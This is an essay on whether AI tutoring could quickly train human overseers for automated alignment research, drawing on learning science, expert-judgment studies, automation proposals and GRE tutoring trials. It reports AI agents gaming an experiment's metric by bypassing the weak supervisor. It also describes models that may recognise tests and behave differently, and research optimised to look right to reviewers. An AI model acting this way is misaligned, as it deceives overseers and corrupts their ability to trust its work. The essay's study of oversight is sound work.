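# Whether AI Assistance Can Rapidly Train New Alignment Experts Later

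## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Much of this work is research. For example, people design tests for dishonesty, try them on models, and argue about what the results imply for stronger systems. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work of proposing, running and writing up such studies. An overseer is a human who directs this research and decides whether anyone should rely on its conclusions.

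The just-in-time assumption is that nobody has to train these overseers in advance, because AI systems good enough to do alignment research should also be good enough to teach it and to assist people still learning it. An organization could therefore wait until the need for overseers is clear and then make capable novices competent quickly.

The just-in-time assumption matters because few people are competent to do alignment research. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) counts this among the obstacles to automation, since alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback on what an AI system produces. The assumption implies that the shortage will ease when more experts are needed. If it is false, developers will probably find out late, when they have the least time to train anyone.

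### What an overseer decides

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute sketch how such a program might run. Many copies of one AI system, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce a safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into an overall judgment of how likely Agent N+1 is to be misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

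Suppose Agent N submits a study concluding that the successor is safe. The study put the successor through several thousand situations in which lying would have benefited it, and it lied in almost none of them. The code runs and the statistics are correct, but someone must still decide whether the evaluation measured the right thing. Nobody can safely test the successor where it could do serious harm, so the study measured a stand-in for its behavior there. The successor may be honest, or it may have recognized the situations as tests. Bowkis and colleagues imagine how a small detail could reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested: an AI researcher names a file "scheming_test.py". A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

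The overseer must also judge how strongly the studies support a conclusion when taken together. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all provide evidence of safety but share an assumption about how AI systems behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten are misleading exactly when the shared assumption is false, the probability is one in five. A reader who treated the papers as independent could therefore be far too confident, even after checking each one and finding no errors.

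Bowkis and colleagues call work of this sort "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for a good answer and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The just-in-time assumption has to hold for this part of the job, which is much harder to teach than rerunning an experiment.

### Knowledge, assisted performance and independent judgment

People who call a trainee competent may mean any of three things. She may know the field's content. She may do its tasks well with AI help (assisted performance). Or she may have independent judgment, meaning she can reach a sound verdict without AI help and reject AI advice when it is wrong.

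A trainee might spend two months with an AI tutor and learn enough to pass a written examination. She can explain what an honesty evaluation is and why a model might behave differently when it detects a test. Her instructors then give her twenty flawed studies and an AI assistant, and she finds the flaw in eighteen. The assistant had pointed to the flaw in all eighteen. It called the other two studies sound, and she agreed. Her knowledge is real, and her assisted score is 90 percent, but only the two studies that the assistant misjudged tested her independent judgment, and she got both wrong.

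What overseers can do alone matters even if they will always have AI assistants. An overseer's job is to establish whether AI-produced work is reliable, and her assistant may share weights or training data with the system that produced it. Bowkis and colleagues expect such sharing to make AI errors more correlated than human ones. An engineer who is slow at long division can rely on a calculator because other people have established that calculators are reliable, by means that do not depend on the engineer. Unaided ability matters less for the mechanical parts of review, where a rerun exposes a mistake whoever made it, and most where the overseer has to interpret a result.

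### Why a score earned with the tool on cannot measure learning

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before there were AI assistants. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change in knowledge or behavior, of the sort that supports later use, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Three more terms follow from this:

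- Unassisted performance is how well the same person does once the help has gone.
- Retention is how much of what she learned remains after a delay.
- Transfer is her use of it on problems, or in settings, unlike those she practiced.

In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that training should aim for long-term performance and transfer. They warned that trainers tend to assume that whatever speeds improvement during practice will improve both.

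Better performance in training often does not mean more lasting skill, and a method that improves one can reduce the other. Soderstrom and Bjork review an experiment in which people learned to track a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided them. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterward. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. In another study in the review, trainees learning to troubleshoot a simulated chemical plant made more errors in practice when the problems were more varied, but solved more new problems later. Most of the experiments in this literature test much simpler skills than weighing research, so they cannot show how large the gap would be for an overseer.

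The difficulty is even clearer with an AI assistant, because the score reflects the person and the tool together. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people played an Othello endgame with a chat assistant that the researchers had given the best next move, and 100 people played it without an assistant. Everyone then played two related endgames alone. With help, the first group finished with an average of 27.26 discs, against 21.52 for the second. When both groups played alone, their averages differed by a quarter of a disc, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within the assisted group, people who asked for the answer more often scored higher with the assistant and lower without it.

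That last pattern is a correlation, and one puzzle is hardly a course of training, so the experiment does not show that AI cannot teach Othello. It does show that people's assisted scores were a poor guide to what they could do alone. The unassisted puzzles came in the same sitting and closely resembled the first one, so the study tested near transfer (applying a skill to similar problems) but not retention.

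Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations (SD), which allow comparison between studies with different scoring. An effect of 0.3 SD moves an average learner from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The difference of a quarter of a disc was 0.08 SD, or about three percentile points. The unit does not show what a study measured, and the literature on AI in education is often careless about this. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point to a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to investigate "student learning" and reported a gain of 0.7 SD in "academic performance". They think the figure probably reflects immediate success on the task.

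Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out what a sound measure of learning requires when people use AI to check factual claims, a task similar to an overseer's. The later test must exclude the AI system and anything equivalent to it. It must use new claims, since otherwise it may measure memory of the old verdicts, and it must come after an interval, since otherwise it may pick up an effect that soon fades. The result also depends on the comparison group, because people who practice with AI can learn more than people who don't practice but less than people who do the same practice without AI. Anyone deciding whether to train overseers now or later needs both comparisons.

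### When expert judgment deserves trust

An overseer's verdict will rest partly on tacit knowledge, skill that its holders cannot fully write down and usually pass on by working together. Whether such judgment deserves trust was the subject of an unusual collaboration between two psychologists. Daniel Kahneman had made his name by documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein by studying professionals, such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein report that they expected to disagree and mostly did not. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only where two conditions hold:

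- The environment offers regular cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next.
- The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building about to collapse is likely to show early signs, and the commander soon learns whether it collapsed. Picking individual stocks fails because it lacks cues. If public information predicted a stock's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

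One of their cases gives some support to the just-in-time assumption. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents, identified the cues they were using, and built a training program for new nurses around those cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. So tacit knowledge can sometimes be taught, and an AI tutor might extract it faster. But the nurses had acquired their skill on a ward where they soon saw whether an infant fell ill, and where a laboratory test could confirm their judgment.

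Overseers have no equivalent of the blood test. It is unknown whether flawed alignment studies share regular cues, though it is reasonable to think that many do. Feedback is the harder condition to meet. An overseer who wrongly approves a study may learn of the mistake only when the successor misbehaves somewhere it can do damage, which is why Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops by which other sciences correct themselves. Until then, her colleagues agree with her and the deployed system behaves well in everyday use, but she would see the same signs if the system were misaligned and had not yet met an opportunity worth taking. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments whose feedback misleads. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid, but who was infecting them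 by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

The two conditions concern intuition, but an overseer can also reason slowly, consult others and break a question into parts. That helps, though Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the parts to remain matters of judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. However, Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual work, where the main check is that humans think about it, and he notes that humans disagree about which existing alignment research is good. It is therefore not obvious who could mark a trainee's answers on conceptual questions.

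The natural substitute is the known-answer case, an exercise or test item whose correct verdict someone has established independently of the trainee and the tutor. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two possible sources: completed research projects whose results are too recent for the AI system to have seen in training, and problems that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for a novice. Such cases would restore rapid, clear feedback, but the skill they train may not transfer to other parts of the job. Kahneman and Klein describe "fractionated expertise", in which a professional is skilled at some tasks of the job and unskilled at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Similarly, a trainee who has practiced on planted statistical errors could become good at finding them but no better at noticing that an evaluation measured the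 wrong thing.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether the just-in-time assumption deserves reliance comes down to four questions.

- How fast can AI help produce an overseer? The measure is the compression factor, ordinary training time divided by the time needed with AI help to reach the same standard. If three years become six months, the factor is six. The number means little unless both groups face the same test without AI.
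- How long does the skill last? Training that someone completes while one generation of AI systems is in use may have to serve for judging the next, so retention over months matters, and so does transfer to studies of a kind nobody had written when the training took place.
- How independent is the resulting judgment? Cases in which the AI advice is right cannot settle this. Trainees have to meet advice that is wrong, and reject it, without also rejecting advice that is right.
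- How would anyone know? Asking the trainees will not do. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence depends more on whether the information hangs together than on its quality, so that redundant and flimsy evidence breeds too much of it. AI help may make matters worse: *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants, in which assistance raised accuracy while people substantially overestimated how well they had done. Existing records are not much help either. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), no study design it reviewed connects individuals' use of general-purpose assistants with the same individuals' unassisted retention and transfer at any meaningful scale.

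## What plans to automate alignment research assume about human overseers

Proposals for automating alignment research differ in how much they leave to people, and for how long. Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. draw on a proposal that Jan Leike published in March 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. People would build a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. Talent was scarce, and Leike hoped that organizations could make progress on alignment by buying more computing power. People would still have to recognize good alignment proposals, perhaps with help from an AI system they trusted.

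### What the plans leave to people

Leike went into more detail in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. OpenAI had recently announced a team, co-led by Leike, to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the team's tasks. People would do the rest, and he thought they should stay in the loop even once they could no longer understand everything the systems were doing. If people do one task in a hundred, and all tasks take equally long, 100 hours of research depend on each hour of human work.

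He said his team was looking in particular for machine learning researchers and engineers who had done little alignment work, and that the humans in the loop might eventually need a very different skillset from the team's own. Both remarks are compatible with the just-in-time assumption, but neither states it. He was hiring years ahead of the need, and he wanted people already skilled in a neighboring field. He also told Filan about a preliminary experiment that counts against the assumption. People who could not code tried to find problems in code with an AI assistant's help, and they did not know what questions to ask. Assistants have improved a great deal since 2023, so the result may not hold today.

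Carlsmith distinguishes an "alignment MVP", which is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, from "hand-off", the point when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of that research. Between the two, people might let the research run and step in only when they see a problem. This could take few hours, but they would need to be able to recognize the problem. Carlsmith doubts that good procedure can fully replace expertise here. He thinks a giant team of average online gig workers would do badly at assessing new research in string theory, even if someone broke the task into small pieces and AI systems debated the relevant considerations in front of them.

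In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, proposes that human graders score AI agents on how they reason, for example on whether they update sensibly on evidence and identify the important uncertainties. Developers would then check the agents against material left out of their training, such as discoveries made after 2020. Once the agents reach better conclusions than people would, Clymer argues, the developer should defer to them. He explains what graders should look for, but not how to train them. His plan mostly assumes that novices won't need to become experts quickly.

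Other proposals fall in between. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes partial deference, in which developers rely on AI systems in some domains that are hard to check while people keep doing the work in others. An earlier post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a more demanding ideal, in which researchers understand alignment well enough to be confident that a model which appears aligned really is before they depend on models for alignment work. Putting human understanding first is close to the opposite of the just-in-time assumption.

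The closest thing to a statement of the assumption is a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The commenter wrote that newcomers do not need five or more years of research to contribute usefully, especially with models helping to "fill in the gaps". But the commenter was defending efforts to bring people into the field now, and neither the comment nor any of the plans above is an argument that training can wait.

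### How the human job changes

According to Bowkis and colleagues, people still set the targets and research directions early in automation, and they put together the safety assessment. People have to weigh the evidence as a whole and judge whether AI-produced results will hold outside the experiments, whether the experiments cover a representative range of situations, and whether a model that scores better on a metric has also improved on what the metric is meant to measure.

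The agents' work looks mechanical but involves many small decisions. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. An overseer who does not know that the agent made these choices will not ask about them.

Later, the agents invent research methods and metrics and write more and more of the safety assessments, using concepts that people may not recognize. People evaluate the output, steer the work, and decide where resources go. Bowkis and colleagues compare these overseers to a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Funding bodies usually use specialist reviewers, which suggests that the overseers would need expertise too.

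This change of role counts partly in favor of waiting. Someone who trains in 2026 may learn details that will be out of date by the time she needs them, and a later course could use current studies. But the later job is also harder to learn. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback pushes AI-produced research to look right to human judges, so the remaining errors are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is correct, bringing a novice up to the standard of the reviewers who supplied the feedback would not be enough, because she would have to catch errors that they missed.

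### What people contributed to two automated studies

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 did alignment research with little direction. Their problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a system more capable than they are. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

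performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after training by the weak model − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model could score 80 at best, and training by the weak model brings the strong model to 75, the gap recovered is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The nine agents worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on tasks the agents had not seen, scoring 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may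 be because the trial was early and simple and tested only one idea. Even so, an overseer who had looked only at the 0.97 would have thought the method more useful than anyone has yet shown it to be.

The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to give that answer. Another was supposed to get the strong model to predict whether a piece of code was right, but it ran the code against tests and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified both entries. To see what is wrong with the math entry, a reviewer has to remember that the experiment was meant to test how a weak model can supervise a strong one, which a high score doesn't measure if the weak model does no teaching. A novice might well learn to spot this trick, but whether she would spot the next one depends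 on how well she understands the purpose of the next experiment.

People also chose the problem and gave each agent a different, vague starting point. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Without the different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic concludes that evaluating research could replace producing ideas as the main bottleneck, and that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. The post does not discuss who those people will be.

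In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less tidy work. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, took on research questions from two unpublished papers and did all of the engineering. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but these judges knew the questions best. The just-in-time assumption requires that a recently trained overseer would have rejected the same work, and the study cannot show whether one would.

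### The argument for waiting

A full case for putting off the training of overseers would need six premises:

1. People will still have to judge AI-produced alignment research when AI systems do most of it.
2. Developers will recognize that they need more overseers early enough to act.
3. AI systems that can do the research can also teach the judgment needed to oversee it.
4. Capable novices will be available, and can reach the required standard in the time left.
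5. Developers will be able to tell who has reached it.
6. Earlier training would add little that later training could not.

Developers may find it hard to recognize when they need more alignment experts, because the need will probably grow gradually. Leike told Filan that he expected AI to take over one type of task at a time, rather than replace one employee at a time. If so, the shortage would have no clear starting date. A developer could reasonably say that the warning has already come, since Anthropic described evaluation as a possible bottleneck in April 2026.

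The premise about teaching is the most doubtful. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts research tasks by how soon AI will take them over. In March 2026, Africa expected near-full automation of well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect AI to replace, within 18 months, the human judgment needed to turn vague worries into precise questions, and he suspected that deciding which research matters would be automated last. This is one researcher's forecast, and he found little quantitative evidence about the tasks he expected AI to take over later. If he is right, though, AI systems will for a time produce a great deal of research while still being poor teachers of how to judge it.

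If AI instead acquires good judgment sooner, it might teach novices well, but Clymer would say that developers should then consider deferring to it, in which case they need fewer overseers. The just-in-time assumption therefore matters most when AI judgment is good enough to teach but people do not yet trust it enough to rely on it. This situation is quite likely, because an AI system can be capable without anyone having shown that it is honest. But people would then have the same reason to doubt it as a teacher, since it may pass its errors on to the people meant to catch them.

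Leike described to Filan a method that would help show who is competent. Someone plants a subtle flaw in a copy of a piece of work, shows people either the original or the copy at random, and counts how often they find the flaw. People only need to agree that the copy is worse, not on how good the original was. This makes cases with known answers easier to produce, though someone still has to confirm that the planted flaw is real.

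### The ignorant client and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to delegation itself. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client does not know that the request makes no sense, and the expert cannot explain why. Wentworth thinks that people who delegate alignment research without understanding it will be in the client's position, not knowing what to ask for and unable to tell a sound answer from a plausible one. Worse, they will not notice that anything has gone wrong, so they cannot improve by trial and error.

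In an example from Wentworth, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, so their manager decides to trust the answer. But the model is only predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet, so its answer has nothing to do with the plan. The example is dated, because developers now train models to answer questions. Wentworth expected the real mistakes to be subtler.

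Part of his argument applies directly to AI tutors. He agrees that better tools can prevent some errors, and retells a story of pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever fixed this. But whoever designs such a fix has to know which error to prevent, so the designer of a tool for alignment research must be an expert or work closely with one, and the same is surely true of someone designing a course.

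Patients can employ doctors without having medical degrees because they rely on checks that other people have made, such as those of a licensing board. The engineer with the calculator also relies on other people's checks. An overseer of AI-produced alignment research is closer to a member of the licensing board than to a patient, because the overseer has to do the checking.

Another fair objection is that if people cannot recognize good alignment research, research by humans alone will fail too. This is a good reply to the claim that even experts cannot judge the research, but it is a much weaker defense of relying on novices. Novices who delegated from the start have not had to find out why their own ideas failed, as people who have worked on a problem for years have.

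A reviewer, writing on the same page where Wentworth's essay appears, raises the more serious objection that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, even someone who fully solved alignment could not convince others that they had. The reviewer then considers an AI system trained to explain its answers in whatever way most helps its audience, which is more or less an AI tutor. But developers would train it on subjects where they can check the explanations and then use it on alignment, where they cannot. The reviewer concludes that a sufficiently cautious developer might still get some value from delegation, but that a reckless one would end up like the client in the sketch.

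Clymer's reply sets a lower standard for human graders, who need to recognize good reasoning but do not need correct beliefs about alignment. He compares them to the sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving. He says the plan works only if the agents are not seriously misaligned to begin with. A commenter objected that the danger is subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work, and that finding a model's mistakes in math or code could take longer than doing the task from scratch. Someone in the thread replied that models trained to look for subtle problems would find them to the extent that humans can identify them, which still leaves the plan dependent on the humans' ability.

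Wentworth concludes that people who hope to automate alignment research should build their own expertise now. People much more optimistic about automation than he is can agree, since doing the research teaches people what progress looks like and leaves behind finished projects on which to train and test both AI systems and newcomers. He also thinks partial understanding helps, because a client who knows somewhat more will usually catch somewhat more problems. This also gives some support to just-in-time training, since a short course may be useful even if it does not produce an expert.

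### Whether to train newcomers at all

Short timelines lead some people to conclude instead that newcomers are no longer worth training. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guesses that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never match the best AI systems in research ability, and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. One could add that there may be very few jobs managing large numbers of research agents, and that giving those jobs to beginners would be unwise.

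This is a reasonable argument for training fewer people, but not for training them later. Anyone who starts later has less time to catch up. And if the few overseer posts should go to experienced people, those people must get their experience beforehand.

Another reply in the same thread reports that people, including some university students, often go from first getting engaged to doing useful work in less than a year. That is encouraging, and it does not depend on better AI tutors. However, beginners' useful work is often well-specified technical work, which Africa expects AI to take over first. He recommends that funders stop paying for such work and invest heavily in researchers with good judgment. That may be right for the next two years, but many of today's senior researchers developed their judgment while doing junior work, and he does not say how their successors would develop theirs.

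### How much time there would be

A simple calculation shows how much speed the just-in-time assumption requires. Suppose that ordinary training takes 48 months, roughly the length of a doctorate. A developer realizes that it needs overseers in six months, and wants to spend three of those months testing them, since a test of retention has to come after a delay. That leaves three months for training:

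required compression factor = ordinary training time ÷ (window − testing time) = 48 ÷ (6 − 3) = 16

Some parts of training may not go faster with any tutor. A trainee may have to wait for an experiment to finish, or wait months to see whether a research direction she favored produces useful results. If a fifth of the training is like this, that part takes 9.6 months, and the whole can go at most five times faster even if the rest takes no time. For the six-month plan to succeed, the fixed part could be at most a sixteenth of the training.

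The window could be longer. *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post by OpenAI, gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, which is 17 months after October 2026. This date is a target rather than a forecast, and it concerns AI research in general, but it gives the calculation a real date. The table also includes a narrower 12-month course for overseers who would learn to judge only certain kinds of study. All the training times are illustrative.

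| Ordinary training | Window | Left after 3 months of testing | Compression factor needed | Speed-up needed on the rest if a fifth is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 6 months | 3 months | 16 | Impossible |
| 48 months | 17 months | 14 months | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 17 months | 14 months | None | None |

A developer that started in October 2026 with a narrow course would not need a faster tutor. With the full course, it would need the compressible part to go almost nine times faster, and faster still with each month of delay. By early 2027, the fixed part and the testing alone would take up all the remaining time.

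These figures depend heavily on the guesses behind them. AI systems may shorten the waiting by running experiments faster, and nobody has measured what share of an overseer's training is fixed. The strongest argument for the just-in-time assumption is that the ordinary course could be much shorter than 48 months, because judging research does not require every skill needed to do it. That could be true, but it depends on what the job requires, not on how good AI tutors will be, and it would mean that training people now would also take less time.

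### The cost of training too many or too few

Training people who turn out to be unneeded wastes money and some of their careers. For example, 100 trainees at $150,000 a year for four years would cost $60 million. For comparison, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work gave away over $150 million in 2025. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that these people will be needed and that nobody could train replacements in time. The spending then breaks even if having them in that case is worth $600 million. This condition is not demanding, since the alternative might be deploying a misaligned system that nobody can recall.

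The calculation leaves out the time experienced researchers would have to spend teaching, which may be scarcer than money. It also assumes that early training stays useful, which is uncertain if the overseer's job changes as much as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

A developer that knew it had too few overseers could delay deployment until it had enough, so a shortage would not in itself cause a disaster, though the developer would lose time and perhaps its lead over competitors. It would be more dangerous for a developer to train people quickly and wrongly believe them competent, because it would then see no reason to delay.

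Developers could train a small group of overseers in advance and expand it later with AI help, if that help proves good enough. In the meantime, the first group could design the later course, confirm the planted flaws and decide what counts as passing. Even a plan to train overseers at the last minute needs some experts beforehand to do this work.

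## Experiments in which AI acts as the tutor

The case for training overseers later depends on AI being able to teach judgment. The best evidence that AI can teach at all comes from randomized trials in school and university subjects, where students learn material with settled answers from a system built or prompted to teach. Such systems differ from the ordinary chatbots people use while they study or work, which often just supply the answer.

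People hoped for machine tutors long before chatbots existed. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal human tutor outperformed conventionally taught students by about two standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 98th percentile. He asked how schools could afford to give every student the same benefit, a question now known as the two-sigma problem. Developers tried to solve it with intelligent tutoring systems, programs that track what a student knows and choose the next problem or hint accordingly. In 2011, a review by Kurt VanLehn found that some of these systems taught about as well as human tutors.

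People still use Bloom's figure to explain what AI tutors might achieve. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* describes four AI tutors for pharmacy students. Active users of one of them scored higher than non-users, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use also varied a good deal between students, and without random assignment, the higher scores may only reflect that keener students used the tutor more.

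### An hour of tutoring for a graduate admissions test

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of the randomized trials, compared AI tutors, expert human tutors and no tutoring among 2,383 people, most of them aged 18 to 24. Participants studied for the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use for admission. They took a 27-question test in math or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes going over their mistakes. They then spent an hour being tutored or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Immediately afterwards, they took a second test alone, with new questions on the same concepts. About half took the two tests in the reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty between the tests would not be mistaken for learning.

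Each AI tutor received the student's first test, planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by text chat. The human tutors taught by video call. Handshake AI, the company that ran the platform, funded the study, and its researchers wrote it. They have released the data, so others can check the results.

Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than students with no tutor, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. The untutored students also improved, by 7.8 points, after doing little more than taking a test and reviewing it, so more than half of the AI group's improvement would probably have happened without the tutor. Scores on the first test had a standard deviation of about 20 points, which makes the benefit of AI tutoring about 0.3 SD. The benefit of human tutoring was 7.04 points, or about 0.35 SD. Both are far below the two SD that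 Bloom reported, though the tutoring here lasted only an hour.

The average gain with AI was 0.58 points lower than with human tutors. The researchers required the whole 90 percent confidence interval for this difference to lie within 4.09 points of zero to call the two equivalent, and it ran from -2.18 to 1.03. The margin was generous, because AI tutoring could lose more than half of the human tutors' benefit and still fall within it. The interval is more reassuring, because even at its lower end AI tutoring keeps roughly 70 percent of that benefit.

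The comparison includes only 140 sessions with human tutors, against 2,139 with AI, and nine people did all the human tutoring in each subject. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their statistical approximation uncertain. Equivalence held for math but not for verbal reasoning, where the human tutors were 2.19 points ahead.

Even taken at face value, the finding of equivalence is little evidence that AI tutors can speed up training. If an hour with an AI tutor teaches as much as an hour with an expert, the trainee learns no faster than she would with the expert. AI tutors could instead increase the number of people trained, since the cheapest model cost about seven cents a session, against a reference price of $75 for a human tutor. This could matter a good deal in alignment, where experienced researchers have little time to teach.

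The trial had no group that spent the hour on practice problems alone, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the tutor rather than the practice. It is also unclear how well the result applies to people who start out strong, as most trainee overseers would. In math, AI tutoring clearly beat no tutoring among students who scored low on the first test, but the difference was inconclusive among the highest scorers.

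### Whether stronger models teach better

A developer that waits to train alignment experts would benefit if tutoring improved along with the models. StudentBench allows a rough check of this because its twelve AI tutors differed widely in strength and price, and all twelve taught both subjects.

| Tutor | Average gain (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
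| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 | 13.1 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8 to 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 12.0 to 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 11.3 to 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 11.1 to 15.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 9.8 to 14.5 |
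| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

If all twelve taught equally well, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about three times in four (p = 0.755). Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model, did about as well as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. Opus 5 finished below the older Opus 4.8.

A model's strength may still affect how well it tutors. Each AI tutor taught about 160 sessions, so the gap between any two of them is uncertain by more than three points either way, which is half the gain from AI tutoring. The top three tutors were the two "Pro" models and Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning. Across the twelve tutors, cost and gain had a correlation of 0.38, but with so few tutors that could easily be chance.

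A stronger model's slower replies may also offset some of the benefit of its higher quality. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, while GPT-5.4 mini took 1.9 seconds. In the math sessions, faster replies were correlated with more messages from the student, more messages with more practice problems solved, and more problems solved with larger gains. These correlations don't establish causation, but a student who waits half a minute for every reply plausibly gets less practice.

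Expert GRE tutors also compared the AI tutors' lesson plans without knowing which model had written them. They had clear preferences and particularly favored the Opus models' plans. Yet Opus 5's students had the third-lowest gains of the twelve. A developer choosing a tutor for overseers should therefore not rely on how good its lessons look to experts.

GRE math is a limited guide to how well future models will tutor. It goes no further than a second high-school algebra course, which even the weakest of these models presumably knew well, and extra capability may add little when every tutor already knows the answers. In a subject that is hard for the models themselves, a stronger model could teach things that a weaker one gets wrong, so tutoring in alignment might improve with capability even if GRE tutoring does not.

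Northcutt and colleagues suggest that their results may be a lower bound because models will improve. They may be right, but their own comparison gives this little support, and they did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Better instructions might also help. Math students tutored by Opus 5 gained 18.8 points when the model had detailed teaching instructions and 15.3 when it had basic ones. But these groups took part at different times, the difference could be due to chance, and the detailed instructions had done worse in an earlier pilot with other models.

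### Trials in schools and universities

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a seven-week trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran in ordinary math lessons. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When a student got the opening question of a unit wrong, the platform gave her either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. In the tutored group, each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor vetted every message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it.

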